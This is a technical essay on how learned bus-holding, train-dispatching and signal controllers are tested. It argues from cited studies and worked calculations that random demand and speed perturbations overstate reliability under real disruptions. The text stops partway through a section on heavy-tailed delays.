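# Stress-testing learned transit controllers: why mild demand and speed perturbations can overstate reliability, and how to design disruption scenarios

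## Learned transit controllers and the disturbances they face

A learned transit controller is software that decides when to hold a bus at a stop, release a train onto a line or change a traffic signal, using a rule it learned through training rather than fixed instructions from an engineer. The training method is usually reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions in a simulator, receives a numerical score for each, and gradually comes to favour the ones that score well. To test such a controller, researchers commonly rerun the simulation with passenger demand and vehicle speeds varying at random around their usual values, and call the controller robust if the service stays regular. Passing this test shows that the controller can manage a day when crowds and traffic differ somewhat from the average. It is much less clear whether the controller can manage a day when a crash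 closes the road or a fifth of the buses never leave the garage.

### How buses bunch, and how holding separates them

Riders of a frequent bus route mostly turn up without checking a timetable, so the number waiting at a stop depends on the headway, the time between one bus and the next. This makes the service unstable. A bus that loses two minutes at a junction has more people than usual to pick up at the next stop. Boarding them takes longer, so the bus falls further behind and has even more people to pick up at the following stop. The bus behind it has fewer people to pick up, so it gains on the late bus until the two travel as a pair with a long gap in front of them, a pattern called bunching.

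A short delay can quickly cause two buses to bunch. Suppose buses run every 10 minutes, two passengers a minute arrive at every stop, and each takes 3 seconds to board. *Robust Dynamic Bus Control* (Wang and Sun, 2021) uses the same boarding time in its simulator. Under these assumptions, each minute of lateness adds 6 seconds of boarding at every stop, so the delay grows by a tenth from stop to stop, provided the bus in front keeps time. A two-minute delay grows to just over five minutes after ten stops. By then the following bus is nearly five minutes early, and the 10-minute headway between them has almost disappeared.

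Buses can bunch without a major disruption. *Mitigating Bus Bunching with Reinforcement Learning Enhanced by Semantic Stop Embedding* (Dong and Gayah, 2026) lists small deviations in travel time, passenger arrivals, signals and driver behaviour among the triggers. *From Observation to Intervention* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) plots one day of real bus movements on route 3 in Chengdu, China. Many buses that left the terminal at nearly even headways had closed up into groups further down the line.

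Uneven headways make passengers wait longer on average, even when the operator runs just as many buses. Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025), in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*, compute the average wait as H/2 × (1 + (σ/H)²), where H is the mean headway and σ its standard deviation. Even 10-minute headways give an average wait of 5 minutes. Headways that alternate between 2 and 18 minutes have the same mean but give an average wait of 8.2 minutes, because most people arrive during the long gaps. They then crowd onto the bus that ends the gap.

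Holding means keeping a bus at a stop for longer than boarding requires. When a bus gets too close to the one ahead, the driver waits on instruction from a supervisor or an on-board display, which widens the gap in front and shrinks the gap behind. The even-headway rule that Rodriguez and colleagues describe sets the hold at half the difference between the headway behind and the headway in front, with a minimum of zero. A bus 4 minutes behind its leader and 12 minutes ahead of its follower waits 4 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes on either side. Holding delays the passengers already aboard, and if every trip takes longer, the operator needs more vehicles to maintain the same frequency. Researchers also use simple rules like this as baseline controllers against which they compare learned ones.

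Operators can also skip stops, limit boarding, turn buses back before the terminal or adjust bus speeds. *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* (2025) argues that holding is more practical than adjusting speed because drivers respond late to speed instructions and road conditions limit how well they can follow them, whereas holding at terminals and major stops is already accepted practice.

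### How a controller learns to hold

The even-headway rule takes no account of how many people are on the bus or how many are waiting for it. Reinforcement learning replaces the formula with a function that training can adjust. In Wang and Sun's version a decision falls due whenever a bus reaches a stop. The controller receives four numbers: the headway to the bus in front, the headway to the bus behind, the passengers on board and the passengers waiting at the stop. It returns a number *a* between 0 and 1, the fraction of a maximum holding time for which the bus should wait. The bus waits, drives on, and at the next stop the simulator issues a reward:

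reward = −(1 − w) × CV² − w × a

CV² is the variance of the headways divided by the square of their mean, so it is zero when the buses are evenly spaced and grows as they bunch. The weight w, which Wang and Sun set at 0.2, controls how heavily holding is penalised. Both terms are penalties, so the best possible reward is zero, for perfect spacing with no holding. At w = 0.2, a hold of the maximum length lowers the reward as much as a rise of 0.25 in CV². Training adjusts the function to maximise the sum of rewards over the rest of the run, with later rewards usually counting for less, so a hold that lowers the reward at one stop can still raise the total if it prevents bunching several stops later.

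Other designs use the same control loop but change the inputs, actions and rewards. Dong and Gayah give the controller the distances to the neighbouring buses and a description of the stop, let it choose from a set of fixed holding times, and add a penalty for each new case of bunching. Rodriguez and colleagues use holds in steps of 30 seconds and reward savings in passengers' waiting time, less the extra waiting and riding time that the hold causes. Since live passenger counts are rarely available, they estimate loads from historical averages and the observed headway. The inputs in all of these designs describe gaps, loads and places, but not why a gap has opened.

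Shen and colleagues point out that a controller learning by trial and error on real streets would make mistakes that affect passengers, so they train theirs on logged GPS records of buses that nobody was controlling. Most developers use a simulator instead, and the controller's training distribution is then the range of conditions the simulator produces and how often each occurs. Rodriguez and colleagues built their simulator from ordinary operating data, taking running times between stops from records of past trips and generating passengers according to observed demand. They then used the trained controller on two Chicago bus routes in 2022 and 2023, with supervisors relaying its recommended holds to drivers. To their knowledge, this was the first live use of reinforcement learning in bus operations control.

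### Train dispatching and traffic signals

Some of the evidence on how learned controllers behave under disruption comes from railways and road junctions. A train dispatcher watches a corridor for conflicts, such as two trains due on the same section of track, and resolves them by reordering or rerouting trains. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, a project that included researchers from the Swiss railway company SBB, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) divide this task between two learned policies. One decides whether a waiting train should enter the network now or later, and the other decides at each switch whether a running train keeps to its planned path, deviates or stops. The simulated disruptions are train malfunctions, and the failure the researchers most want to avoid is deadlock, in which a train cannot move again for the rest of the run. The German infrastructure manager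 DB InfraGO is instead piloting a dispatching assistant that solves an optimisation problem. In *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, Zieger and Richta (2025) explain that the company chose this approach because it may not discriminate between train operators, and because it is hard to explain a learned model's recommendation or prove that it is the best one. Their system uses machine learning only to guide the optimiser's search.

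A signal controller at a junction chooses which phase to run next, where a phase is a set of movements that get a green light together. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) treats each junction as a separate agent that receives local traffic readings, selects a phase for a fixed interval, and is rewarded for keeping congestion and delay low. No agent observes the whole network, which matters once a blocked lane pushes queues and diverted drivers towards junctions some distance away. The experiments concern general road traffic, so they apply to bus holding mainly by analogy, although buses wait in the same queues.

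### Everyday variation, disruption, and lost data or compliance

Everyday variation consists of the irregularities of a normal working day, such as a longer red light or a school group at one stop. The road is open, all vehicles are in service and the data arrive. Nominal conditions are ordinary operation, including this variation.

A disruption changes what the system can do. When a crash blocks a lane, the road's capacity falls and people behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues model drivers who reroute once they learn of the incident, slow down as they approach it and change lanes to get past. Rail practice often distinguishes disturbances from disruptions by the response they require. A revised timetable is enough to absorb a small disturbance, while a disruption may also force the operator to reassign trains and crews.

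Missing data or driver non-compliance can stop a controller from observing or influencing a route even when traffic and passenger demand are unchanged. In the Chicago pilots, supervisors on route 81 passed on 80 adjusted departure times at the terminal, and drivers left within 45 seconds of the instruction in 28 cases, or 35 percent. On route 66, where supervisors met drivers at stops along the way, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that drivers had followed 99 of 174 holding instructions, or 56.9 percent. To prepare for imperfect compliance, they had trained the controller on drivers who carried out a random share of each hold, between half and all of it. Compliance in the pilots was less random, since drivers at the terminal complied less the further an instruction departed from the timetable, and on both routes the drivers of non-compliant trips tended to be more senior.

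How noncompliance is distributed across vehicles may matter more than the average compliance rate. Rodriguez and colleagues summarise a 2015 simulation study by Phillips and colleagues in which holding kept 88 percent of its maximum benefit when every vehicle had the same 50 percent chance of complying. Performance dropped substantially when certain vehicles never complied.

The boundaries between these categories are blurred. *Robustness and disturbances in public transport* (Ge, Voß and Xie, 2022) sorts disturbances along a dozen or so dimensions, including probability, impact, duration and recurrence, and *Analyzing the impact of different degrees of disruptions in multimodal public transport* (2019) points to the range of events between a single delay and a long interruption. Even missing buses, which would usually count as a disruption, can become nominal. When the first Chicago pilot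 ran in October 2022, driver shortages were causing the agency to cancel 15 to 25 percent of the day's scheduled trips on route 81, a similar rate to the preceding weeks. When judging a test, the name of the event therefore matters less than whether the controller trained on anything similar and whether the event removes something the controller depends on, such as a road, a vehicle, a data feed or a driver who follows instructions.

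A perturbation test multiplies demand, speed or both by random factors within the range of everyday variation, and leaves the network, fleet and data feeds intact. Wang and Sun, who run both these tests and harsher ones, class such conditions as normal daily operation and consider them easy to handle. A stress test runs the controller through a designed set of disruption scenarios to find where and how it fails. Each scenario is an event with a specified place, start time, duration and severity, such as the closure of one lane near a given stop for 40 minutes from 8:10, or the loss of the vehicle-location feed on half the route for 20 minutes. Some disruptions are easy to simulate. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a tester can inject demand changes and sensor failures as noise or masked data, whereas a realistic incident also requires a model of how drivers respond.

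Calling a controller "robust" does not show which of the two tests it has passed. Nguyen and colleagues define robustness in signal control as stable and efficient performance across demand fluctuations, incidents, sensor failures and environmental disruptions. A controller that has passed only a perturbation test has met only the mildest part of that definition, but readers who take "robust" in its full sense will assume it meets the rest.

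### Service quality and physical safety

A bad holding decision makes people wait, crowds one bus and empties another. It does not ordinarily cause a collision, because the driver still judges when it is safe to pull out. In Chicago, the software capped the recommended holds to prevent excessive waits or lateness, and offered the even-headway recommendation as a fallback when data were missing or the situation was unlike anything in training.

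Railways put separate machinery between a dispatching decision and a moving train. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) describes interlocking that permits only routes that do not conflict, automatic train protection that enforces speed and the limit up to which a train may proceed, and supervision that regulates traffic above the level of the individual train. Learned dispatching belongs in the supervision layer. *Formal Methods in Railways* (2021) notes that the supervision system in advanced metros commands the routes, as a person does on more traditional lines, but the interlocking still controls the points and signals. The interlocking should therefore reject a dispatcher's request for two conflicting routes, whether a person or a program made it. In the United States, positive train control can also prevent incidents caused by dispatcher error or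 mistakes in the cab, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018). In Germany, according to Zieger and Richta, a signal setter who carries the safety-related responsibility acts on the dispatcher's decisions. Under the planned integration, the signal setter will be able to reject a recommendation that the dispatcher has accepted.

Traffic signals have a comparable hardware safeguard called a conflict monitor. If it detects an unsafe condition, such as green for two conflicting movements, it overrides the controller and switches every signal head to flashing. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023) describes conflict monitors as present at all intersections.

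These layers prevent crashes but do little for punctuality. Fail-safe equipment stops trains when something goes wrong, and Athar and colleagues point out that a safe stop can still bring a whole network to a standstill. A dispatching policy can therefore fail badly in a disruption without endangering anyone, and most published tests measure this kind of failure. Railways use formal safety cases to provide separate evidence that a system will not injure people. Castagna and colleagues leave safety out of their model, which is defensible for a dispatcher working above an interlocking but would not be for software that replaced the interlocking.

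## What a demand-and-speed perturbation test measures

Wang and Sun review earlier research on holding and observe that most of it represents uncertainty only through random changes in demand and speed. They consider this too easy a test and say it is harder to cope with disrupted services, road incidents and demand surges. Their own study also uses a test based on random changes in demand and speed.

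*Robust dynamic bus controls considering delay disturbances and passenger demand uncertainty* (Li, Liu and Yang, 2019), one of the earlier studies they cite, shows what "robust" had come to mean. It specifies an uncertainty set, the range within which delays and demand may vary, and derives a mix of holding and speed control intended to keep the line stable within that range. The analysis covers only what is in the set, so it accounts for a closed road only if the designer included one. Wang and Sun also cite an exception, a 2019 study by van der Werff and colleagues that evaluated holding under a detour and a traffic disruption.

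### Two formulas and four routes

Wang and Sun simulate four trunk bus routes in an Asian city, R1 to R4, using demand from smart-card records. Each route is more than 15 km long and has over 40 stops. They train the controllers on R1 only, then run them on the other three routes with no further learning.

In a check of the simulator against smart-card records for R1, simulated and actual boarding times correlate at 0.999, and journey times at 0.983. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because boarding times are times of day spread over 14 hours of service. Even with typical errors of ten minutes, the correlation would still be about 0.999.

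The perturbations come from two formulas:

demand from stop *i* to stop *j* = usual demand × p_d, where p_d ~ N(1, σ_d²)

speed between stops *i* and *j* = usual speed × p_s, where p_s ~ N(1, σ_s²)

N(1, σ²) is a normal distribution centred on 1, with about two-thirds of draws within σ of the centre. At σ_s = 0.1, about two-thirds of speeds are therefore within 10 percent of their usual value. One set of tests raises σ_s from 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3 with σ_d fixed at 1, and the other raises σ_d from 1 to 2 and 3 with σ_s fixed at 0.1. No test combines the highest levels of both.

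Training used the same formulas. For each training run, Wang and Sun drew σ_d at random between 0 and 3 and σ_s between 0 and 0.3, ranges that include every noise level in the tests. The tests therefore use noise of a kind and strength already covered in training, and only the routes other than R1 are new to the controller.

### What the tests found

Wang and Sun compare eight policies: no control, a rule that holds a bus according to the headway in front of it, and six learned controllers. Their own controller, IQNC-M, learns the distribution of future rewards instead of the average. During training, it also gives a bus more credit for what happens after it holds if few other buses hold in the meantime. The table shows the average wait without control at the three noise levels and how much IQNC-M changed it.

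| Route | Noise that increases | Wait without control (s) | Change with IQNC-M (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (trained) | Speed | 527 / 548 / 578 | −46 / −65 / −75 |
| R1 (trained) | Demand | 527 / 560 / 564 | −46 / −76 / −80 |
| R2 (untrained) | Speed | 553 / 562 / 581 | −127 / −130 / −129 |
| R2 (untrained) | Demand | 553 / 578 / 656 | −127 / −121 / −103 |
| R3 (untrained) | Speed | 571 / 588 / 632 | −55 / −68 / −94 |
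| R3 (untrained) | Demand | 571 / 653 / 816 | −55 / −63 / −36 |

On R1 the gain grows with the noise. Stronger noise makes the headways more uneven, which leaves more for holding to correct, so up to a point a harder test makes the controller look better. This pattern and the narrow spread between learned methods both fit the view that the conditions are easy. Wang and Sun's figures do not support their claim that controllers lacking information about other buses' holds "essentially fail" under speed noise. A controller in which each bus ignores the others cuts waits on R1 by 27, 43 and 51 seconds as the noise increases. Their own earlier method, which they count among the successes, cuts them by 31, 48 and 56 seconds.

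Under speed noise on R1, IQNC-M shortens waits but adds between 310 and 320 seconds of travel time. Wang and Sun define travel time as a bus's run from one terminus to the other, but the uncontrolled figure of 1,019 seconds for a 17.4 km route would require an average speed of 61 km/h, about twice the simulator's usual speed. The travel-time column more likely records how long passengers spend on board. If so, the average rider saves 46 seconds at the stop but spends five minutes longer on the bus. The reward function has no term for passengers' total time, so a controller can score well on it and still leave riders worse off.

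Even in the mild test, IQNC-M helps less on R3 as demand noise rises. At the highest demand noise, the uncontrolled wait climbs to 816 seconds, yet the gain from IQNC-M falls from 55 seconds to 36. Perfectly even headways at the route's mean of 931 seconds would give an average wait of about 466 seconds. This baseline is rough because planned headways differ between peak and off-peak, but relative to it, IQNC-M removes half of the excess waiting at the lowest demand noise and a tenth at the highest. One possible cause is that buses fill up, which holding cannot fix. The gain also shrinks on R2 as demand noise rises, though much less.

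### How mild is mild?

The strongest speed perturbation, σ_s = 0.3, can slow a bus as much as the interruption that Wang and Sun simulate separately, in which a bus's speed drops to a tenth of normal. A speed factor of 0.1 is three standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of drawing one that low is 0.00135. R1 has 59 services a day and 45 links between stops, which makes about 2,650 link journeys. If each journey has its own draw, three or four will be this slow on an average day. A link that usually takes 46 seconds then takes nearly eight minutes.

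The test almost never includes several interruptions together. If the draws are independent, the probability that four given buses all draw a factor of 0.1 or less is 0.00135⁴, or about 3 in 10¹². Delays on a real road are not independent, because a crash slows every bus that reaches it. On a route with a bus every 15 minutes, an hour-long blockage will delay about four buses.

Because the links vary independently, delays also tend to cancel out along a trip. At σ_s = 0.1, each 46-second link varies by about 5 seconds. Over 45 links, fast links partly offset slow ones, so a 35-minute run varies by only about half a minute. If one factor affected the whole road, as heavy rain might, the same σ_s would make the run vary by three and a half minutes.

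All this depends on how often the simulator draws a new factor, which the formulas don't specify. If it draws once per link and keeps the value all day, then at σ_s = 0.3 about 6 percent of runs on R1 would contain a link where every bus runs very slowly all day, which would be a disruption by any definition. Anyone repeating the test has to settle how often the factor is drawn first.

Demand averages out in the same way. With a σ_d of 3, some pairs of stops will have seven times their usual traffic. But R1 has 1,035 pairs in one direction, and if all were equally busy and each had its own factor, total demand would vary by only about 9 percent. Real demand is concentrated on fewer pairs, which weakens the averaging but doesn't remove it.

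Because the normal distribution has no lower limit, 16 percent of the demand factors are negative at σ_d = 1 and 37 percent at σ_d = 3. Demand cannot be negative, and Wang and Sun do not explain how the simulator handles these draws. Replacing negative factors with zero raises average demand to 1.08 times its usual level at σ_d = 1 and 1.76 times at σ_d = 3. Redrawing until the factor is positive raises it to about 2.8 times at σ_d = 3. Either way, a test that appears to change only the variability of demand also raises its average, which the results on R3 may partly reflect. Speed factors are barely affected, since only about one in 2,300 is negative even at σ_s = 0.3.

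"Mild" therefore describes the structure of these tests as much as their size. Single draws can be extreme, but if the formulas are read as drawing fresh values frequently, they include no disturbance that persists, affects neighbouring buses together, or removes a road, a vehicle or a data feed.

### Four slow buses and a concert crowd

Wang and Sun also simulate two anomalies that go beyond their perturbation test. In the first, they pick four buses at random and cut their speed to a tenth of normal, as a traffic accident might. In the second, they pick three stops and add 50 passengers to each bus arrival for an hour, to imitate the crowd from a concert. At 3 seconds each, 50 passengers take 150 seconds to board. A bus that serves all three stops during the hour would lose seven and a half minutes and meet 150 extra people, more than its capacity of 120.

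The training procedure Wang and Sun describe includes random noise but no interruptions or surges, so these tests are zero-shot, meaning the controller faces conditions absent from training and cannot learn from them. Wang and Sun report that IQNC-M restores regular service better than the alternatives after the interruption and recovers faster after the surge.

The evidence for this is thin. The preprint presents each anomaly as a set of trajectory plots, with every policy run on the same random seed (the same sequence of chance events). This makes the comparison between policies fair, but it cannot show how often IQNC-M would outperform the other policies if the slow buses or crowded stops were elsewhere. The preprint has no table of waits or recovery times for the anomalies to compare with those for the perturbation tests, so the measurements are much weaker for the harder conditions.

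Both events are also simpler than the real events they represent. The interruption delays four chosen buses, whereas a real accident delays everything that passes along a stretch of road. The concert adds a fixed number of passengers per bus instead of having them arrive over time. A bus that comes after a 20-minute gap finds the same 50 extra people as one that comes after 5 minutes, so the surge itself lacks the feedback that causes bunching.

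### What recent studies vary

The complaint still applies to four bus-holding studies posted between 2024 and 2026. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Generic Bus Holding Control Strategies* (Yu, Wang and Ma, 2024) uses a language model to write and revise the reward function from which the controller learns. The other three are *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control*, the study by Shen and colleagues, and the study by Dong and Gayah. All four generate passengers by a Poisson process, in which people arrive independently at a given average rate, and none tests a disruption.

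| Study | Random travel times or speeds | Further checks | Disruption test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Gamma-distributed times on the real routes | Demand at 70 to 130 percent of normal; different shares of riders able to use either of two lines; 30 generated networks | None |
| *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* | Normally distributed speeds | Three levels of speed noise, in training and in testing | None |
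| Shen and colleagues | Lognormal times fitted to GPS records | Boarding allowed during holds; shifted arrival rates at each stop | None |
| Dong and Gayah | Lognormal times fitted to vehicle-location records | A second route, with and without retraining | None |

The studies differ in how much they claim. Dong and Gayah list robustness to demand shifts and disruptions as future work. Shen and colleagues present their checks as a test of whether the comparison between methods depends on the original settings. They shift arrival rates by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2 passengers a minute. *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* claims the most, using "robust" in its title and referring to "extreme stochastic conditions" in the text. Its strongest noise has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, about 7 km/h. The theory it cites for its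 algorithm concerns bounded changes to the environment, much like the uncertainty set of Li and colleagues.

A few months of travel time records will usually include some crashes, but a simulator fitted to those records doesn't reproduce the disruptions, because it draws each link journey separately from the fitted distribution. A crash that held up five buses in a row becomes five slow journeys scattered over different hours. Fitting does show how large everyday variation should be. On Dong and Gayah's two campus shuttle routes, the standard deviation of link travel times averages 83 and 91 percent of the mean, so Wang and Sun's speed noise of 10 to 30 percent would be modest there even for a normal day.

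Some of the further tests reveal limits without simulating an incident. Yu and colleagues trained their controller on demand within 10 percent of normal. When demand ranged from 70 to 130 percent of normal, it gave shorter average travel times than a simple headway rule at every level, but it beat all the other methods only between 90 and 110 percent. They conclude that covering a wider range of demand may require training on a wider range. When Dong and Gayah moved a trained controller to the second campus route without retraining, the standard deviation of headways fell only from 255 seconds without control to 243. A controller trained from scratch on that route reduced it to 201.

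### The case for perturbation tests

Some controllers fail even in demand and speed perturbation tests. *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* compares three standard learning algorithms by total reward, which is negative, so values nearer zero are better. With speed noise of 1.5 metres per second, the algorithm it recommends, soft actor-critic, scores between −437,000 and −517,000. DDPG, an older algorithm, scores between −953,000 and −1,003,000, about the same as leaving the buses uncontrolled. TD3 does equally badly in all but one set-up. Soft actor-critic scores best at every noise level.

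Yu and colleagues found worse failures on a synthetic route where buses run at constant speed and only passenger arrivals vary. One controller, trained to minimise everyone's total travel time, learned to hold buses for an average of 89.7 seconds, close to the 90-second limit. Its passengers waited 804 seconds on average, against 441 with no holding. A language model that chose the holds directly produced an average wait of 637 seconds. Both did worse than no holding, so a test without disruptions such as road closures is enough to reject them.

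In the same experiment, the best learned controller gave an average wait of 221 seconds and the simple headway rule gave 223, a difference well within the variation between runs. On easy routes, a test with ordinary noise can distinguish working controllers from broken ones without showing which working controller is better.

Perturbation tests also take little computing time. Shen and colleagues trained a controller by trial and error in their simulator in about half an hour on a laptop, and most of that time went on running the simulation. Testing over 100 simulated morning peaks is therefore quick, and it can reveal differences of a few seconds that are too small to detect in a single run. Yu and colleagues repeat each of their main comparisons over 30 random seeds. Because the test consists of a formula and a few parameters, another team can reproduce it on a different route, provided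 the first team reports how often the factors change and how it handles negative ones.

Most days are ordinary, and bunching is mainly a problem on those days. Suppose a controller saves each rider a minute on 98 days out of 100 and delays them by ten minutes on the other two. Each rider still saves 78 minutes overall, and the delay would have to reach 49 minutes on each bad day to cancel the gain. An operator deciding whether holding is worthwhile needs a good estimate of the time saved on ordinary days, and a perturbation test with realistic noise is a sensible way to get it. Harsher tests also require this estimate, because the damage done by a blockage can only be measured against how the same controller performs when the road is open.

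## Why success under small disturbances may not carry over to large ones

A controller that keeps buses evenly spaced under speed noise of 10, 20 and 30 percent may still cope poorly with larger disturbances, for five reasons. The controller can run out of holding time, one event can delay many vehicles together, very long delays can be more common than under a normal distribution, readings can fall outside the range covered in training, and the route itself can change. Each reason matters only under certain conditions, and on some routes a few of them hardly matter.

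### The limits of holding

When a bus runs late, a holding controller can hold the bus in front or let the late bus skip its slack, the short planned wait that operators build in at stops. It cannot make the late bus drive faster. Either action recovers a limited number of seconds per stop, while the extra boarding time grows with the gap between the two buses.

An illustrative model, which describes no particular route, shows what follows. Let e(k) be the excess gap at stop k, the number of seconds by which the headway in front of a late bus exceeds the planned one:

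e(k+1) = (1 + β) × e(k) − u(k), with u(k) between 0 and U

Here β is the extra boarding time that each extra second of headway causes, u(k) is the time the controller recovers at the stop, and U is the most it can recover there. The excess gap e(k) shrinks only if u(k) is larger than β × e(k), so recovery is possible only if e(k) is below U/β. The route described earlier, with two passengers a minute and 3 seconds of boarding per passenger, has β = 0.1. If U is 30 seconds, the threshold is 300 seconds. The table assumes the controller recovers as much as it can at every stop.

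| Excess gap at the start (s) | After 5 stops | After 10 stops | After 20 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 290 | 284 | 274 | 233 |
| 310 | 316 | 326 | 367 |
| 400 | 461 | 559 | 973 |

In tests that used only 100-second gaps, this controller would succeed every time. Near the threshold, success and failure are hard to tell apart at first, even from the trajectories. After five stops, the gap that eventually closes and the gap that never does differ by only 32 seconds.

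How much this matters depends on β. *A Dynamic Holding Strategy to Improve Bus Schedule Reliability and Commercial Speed* (Xuan, Argote and Daganzo, 2011) gives typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the threshold in the model rises to 50 minutes. The campus shuttles that Dong and Gayah simulate are nearer the low end of that range. At the busiest stop on their first route, 0.875 passengers arrive per minute and each takes 1.25 seconds to board, so β is about 0.018. With their 60-second limit on holds, the threshold would be about 55 minutes, for a loop that takes 14 minutes to drive. The limit is a serious constraint on busy routes with slow boarding but barely matters on a quiet shuttle.

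The model also exaggerates how fast delay grows long after the threshold is crossed, because buses fill up. With a planned headway of 10 minutes and an excess gap of 970 seconds, about 52 people are waiting at each stop when the bus arrives. One of Wang and Sun's 120-passenger buses would be full by the third such stop if few people got off. After that, it can board only as many people as get off, so its delay grows more slowly, and the people left behind wait for the next bus.

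### Daganzo's rule and the critical gap

Transport researchers met this threshold long before anyone trained a controller. Daganzo (2009), in *A headway-based approach to eliminate bus bunching*, starts from the observation that practical amounts of slack do not stop large local disruptions from spreading through a whole system. The paper proposes setting each hold from the headway in front of the bus. In the notation of Xuan and colleagues, the rule is:

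hold = d − (α + β) × (h − H)

where d is the slack at the stop, h the headway in front, H the planned headway and α the strength of the correction. As long as the formula gives a positive hold and the bus in front keeps time, an excess gap shrinks by the fraction α at each stop.

With d = 30 seconds and α = β = 0.1, the hold falls to zero at an excess gap of 150 seconds. Beyond that, the bus leaves as soon as boarding ends and moves exactly as in the illustrative model with U equal to the slack. Gaps between 150 and 300 seconds still close, though more slowly than the formula implies, and gaps above 300 seconds grow. At 400 seconds the formula gives a hold of minus 50 seconds, which no driver can carry out. An analyst who overlooked the sign would predict that the gap shrinks to 49 seconds after twenty stops, but it grows to about 970 seconds.

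Daganzo's main argument for the rule is that it needs less slack than holding buses to a timetable, so buses travel faster. In the model, though, halving the slack also halves the critical gap. An operator could therefore gain speed on ordinary days by giving up some of its margin against large disruptions, and a test under ordinary noise would show only the gain in speed.

In *Reducing bunching with bus-to-bus cooperation*, a 2009 working paper that became a journal article in 2011, Daganzo and Pilachowski call the earlier method quite efficient for small disturbances but say it cannot prevent collapse once a gap exceeds the critical size. Xuan and colleagues give a bus breakdown as an example of a disturbance that the method cannot always compensate for.

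Daganzo and Pilachowski adjust each bus's cruising speed according to the spacing on both sides, which slows the bus at the front of the gap. Xuan and colleagues instead hold a bus longer when the headway behind it is longer. In the example above, the bus ahead of a 400-second excess gap would wait an extra 40 seconds, so the gap would shrink to 370 seconds at the next stop instead of growing to 410. If the operator caps holds at 60 seconds, however, that bus can add only 30 seconds to its usual 30, and a threshold reappears at 600 seconds. The learned controllers of Wang and Sun and of Dong and Gayah also use the spacing on both sides and cap the hold.

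According to Daganzo and Pilachowski's formulas, under ordinary noise the rule that uses only the spacing ahead loses 20 percent more speed and produces 25 percent more variance in spacing than the other rule. A test with small perturbations would therefore rank the rules correctly but suggest only a moderate difference between them, even though the first rule collapses after a large enough gap and the other recovers. The evidence for the recovery is weaker than the evidence for the formulas. Daganzo and Pilachowski derive the formulas for buses close to even spacing and check them in 200 simulated runs under random noise, but they report without figures that order returned in further simulations after gaps beyond the critical size.

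### Why ordinary noise rarely reaches the threshold

Suppose each stop in the illustrative model adds a random delay with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and the controller recovers up to 30 seconds. Starting from zero, the gap passes 300 seconds only after a run of stops with large delays. Early delays count for more because they have longer to grow. To cross the threshold, the delays must add up to 300 seconds after each is divided by 1.1 for every earlier stop in the run. If the delays are independent and normally distributed, this weighted sum has a standard deviation of 48 seconds, so 300 seconds is 6.25 standard deviations away. The chance of such a run starting at any given stop is a few in 10 billion, and fewer than one 45-stop trip in 50 million would cross the threshold.

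At 60 seconds of noise per stop, the threshold is only 2.1 standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing it from any stop where the gap starts at zero is about one in 50. A failure that would never appear in simulations at 20 seconds therefore happens daily when the noise is tripled, and nothing in the 20-second results indicates that it will.

Gaps vary more under a controller that corrects more gently. Under Daganzo's rule with the values used above, gaps have a standard deviation of about 46 seconds, and by a rough estimate they still cross the threshold on fewer than one trip in 10,000. A test could reach the threshold sooner by including single long delays, which Wang and Sun's strongest speed noise occasionally produces.

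### One cause, many late vehicles

Suppose buses run every 10 minutes and a crash closes the road for 25 minutes just as one of them arrives. That bus and the next two queue at the closure, then leave together. The first has a 35-minute gap in front of it, which is 25 minutes longer than planned, or five times the threshold in the model. The other two have no gap in front of them. The controller can hold the second and third buses to separate them, but this doesn't help the people waiting in the 35-minute gap. Only the buses already past the crash can shorten that gap, by waiting, which delays their passengers.

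When delays are independent, a late bus usually has punctual neighbours, and holding works by briefly delaying them. If the delays share a cause, the neighbours are late too. This matters when the cause lasts longer than a headway, as it does here, or when the vehicles depend on a common resource. On a dense network, one event can delay many vehicles. The MTA (2025), which runs the New York subway, classes an unplanned event as a major incident if it delays 50 or more trains.

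On railways, delays can also spread between trains because they share carriages and crews. *Cascading dominates large-scale disruptions in transport over complex networks* (Dekker and Panja, 2021) gives the example of a crew member who has 10 minutes to change trains but arrives 16 minutes late. If no replacement is available, the next train leaves 6 minutes late and carries that delay to another part of the country.

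They then follow one Dutch service from Nijmegen through the schedules for a day in December 2017, increasing its initial delay minute by minute. Below 23 minutes, the buffers between duties absorb the delay and no other service is affected. At 23 minutes, the first set of carriages misses its next departure. From 38 minutes on, the delay passed to other services exceeds the original one and rises almost exponentially. A tester who tried every delay up to 20 minutes would conclude that delays do not spread. The calculation covers a single service and assumes that no spare crew or carriages are available, so the 23- and 38-minute thresholds apply only to that case. Disruption on a national scale is not rare, however. Between July 2017 and June 2018, 29 days counted as strongly disrupted on the Dutch railways, about one in 13.

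### Delays that a normal distribution almost rules out

If one link journey in 1,000 also stalls for six minutes on the earlier bus route with 20 seconds of noise per stop, the standard deviation of the delay per stop rises only from 20 to 23 seconds. But about one 45-stop trip in 23 now crosses the threshold, compared with fewer than one in 50 million before. A tester who measured the standard deviation correctly but then drew delays from a normal distribution would miss almost all of these failures.

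Measured delays do have long tails. Briggs and Beck, in *Modelling train delays with q-exponential functions*, recorded more than two million departures from 23 British stations between September 2005 and October 2006. About 80 percent of trains left no more than a minute late. For the rest, they fitted a curve with two parameters, q and b, under which the share of delayed trains more than t minutes late is:

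[1 + b(q − 1)t] ^ (−(2 − q)/(q − 1))

As q approaches 1, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential, and larger values of q give a heavier tail. The table uses their parameters for Reading (q = 1.251, b = 0.268) and Oxford (q = 1.046, b = 0.141), and adds a normal distribution with the same mean (7.5 minutes) and standard deviation (13 minutes) as the Reading curve.

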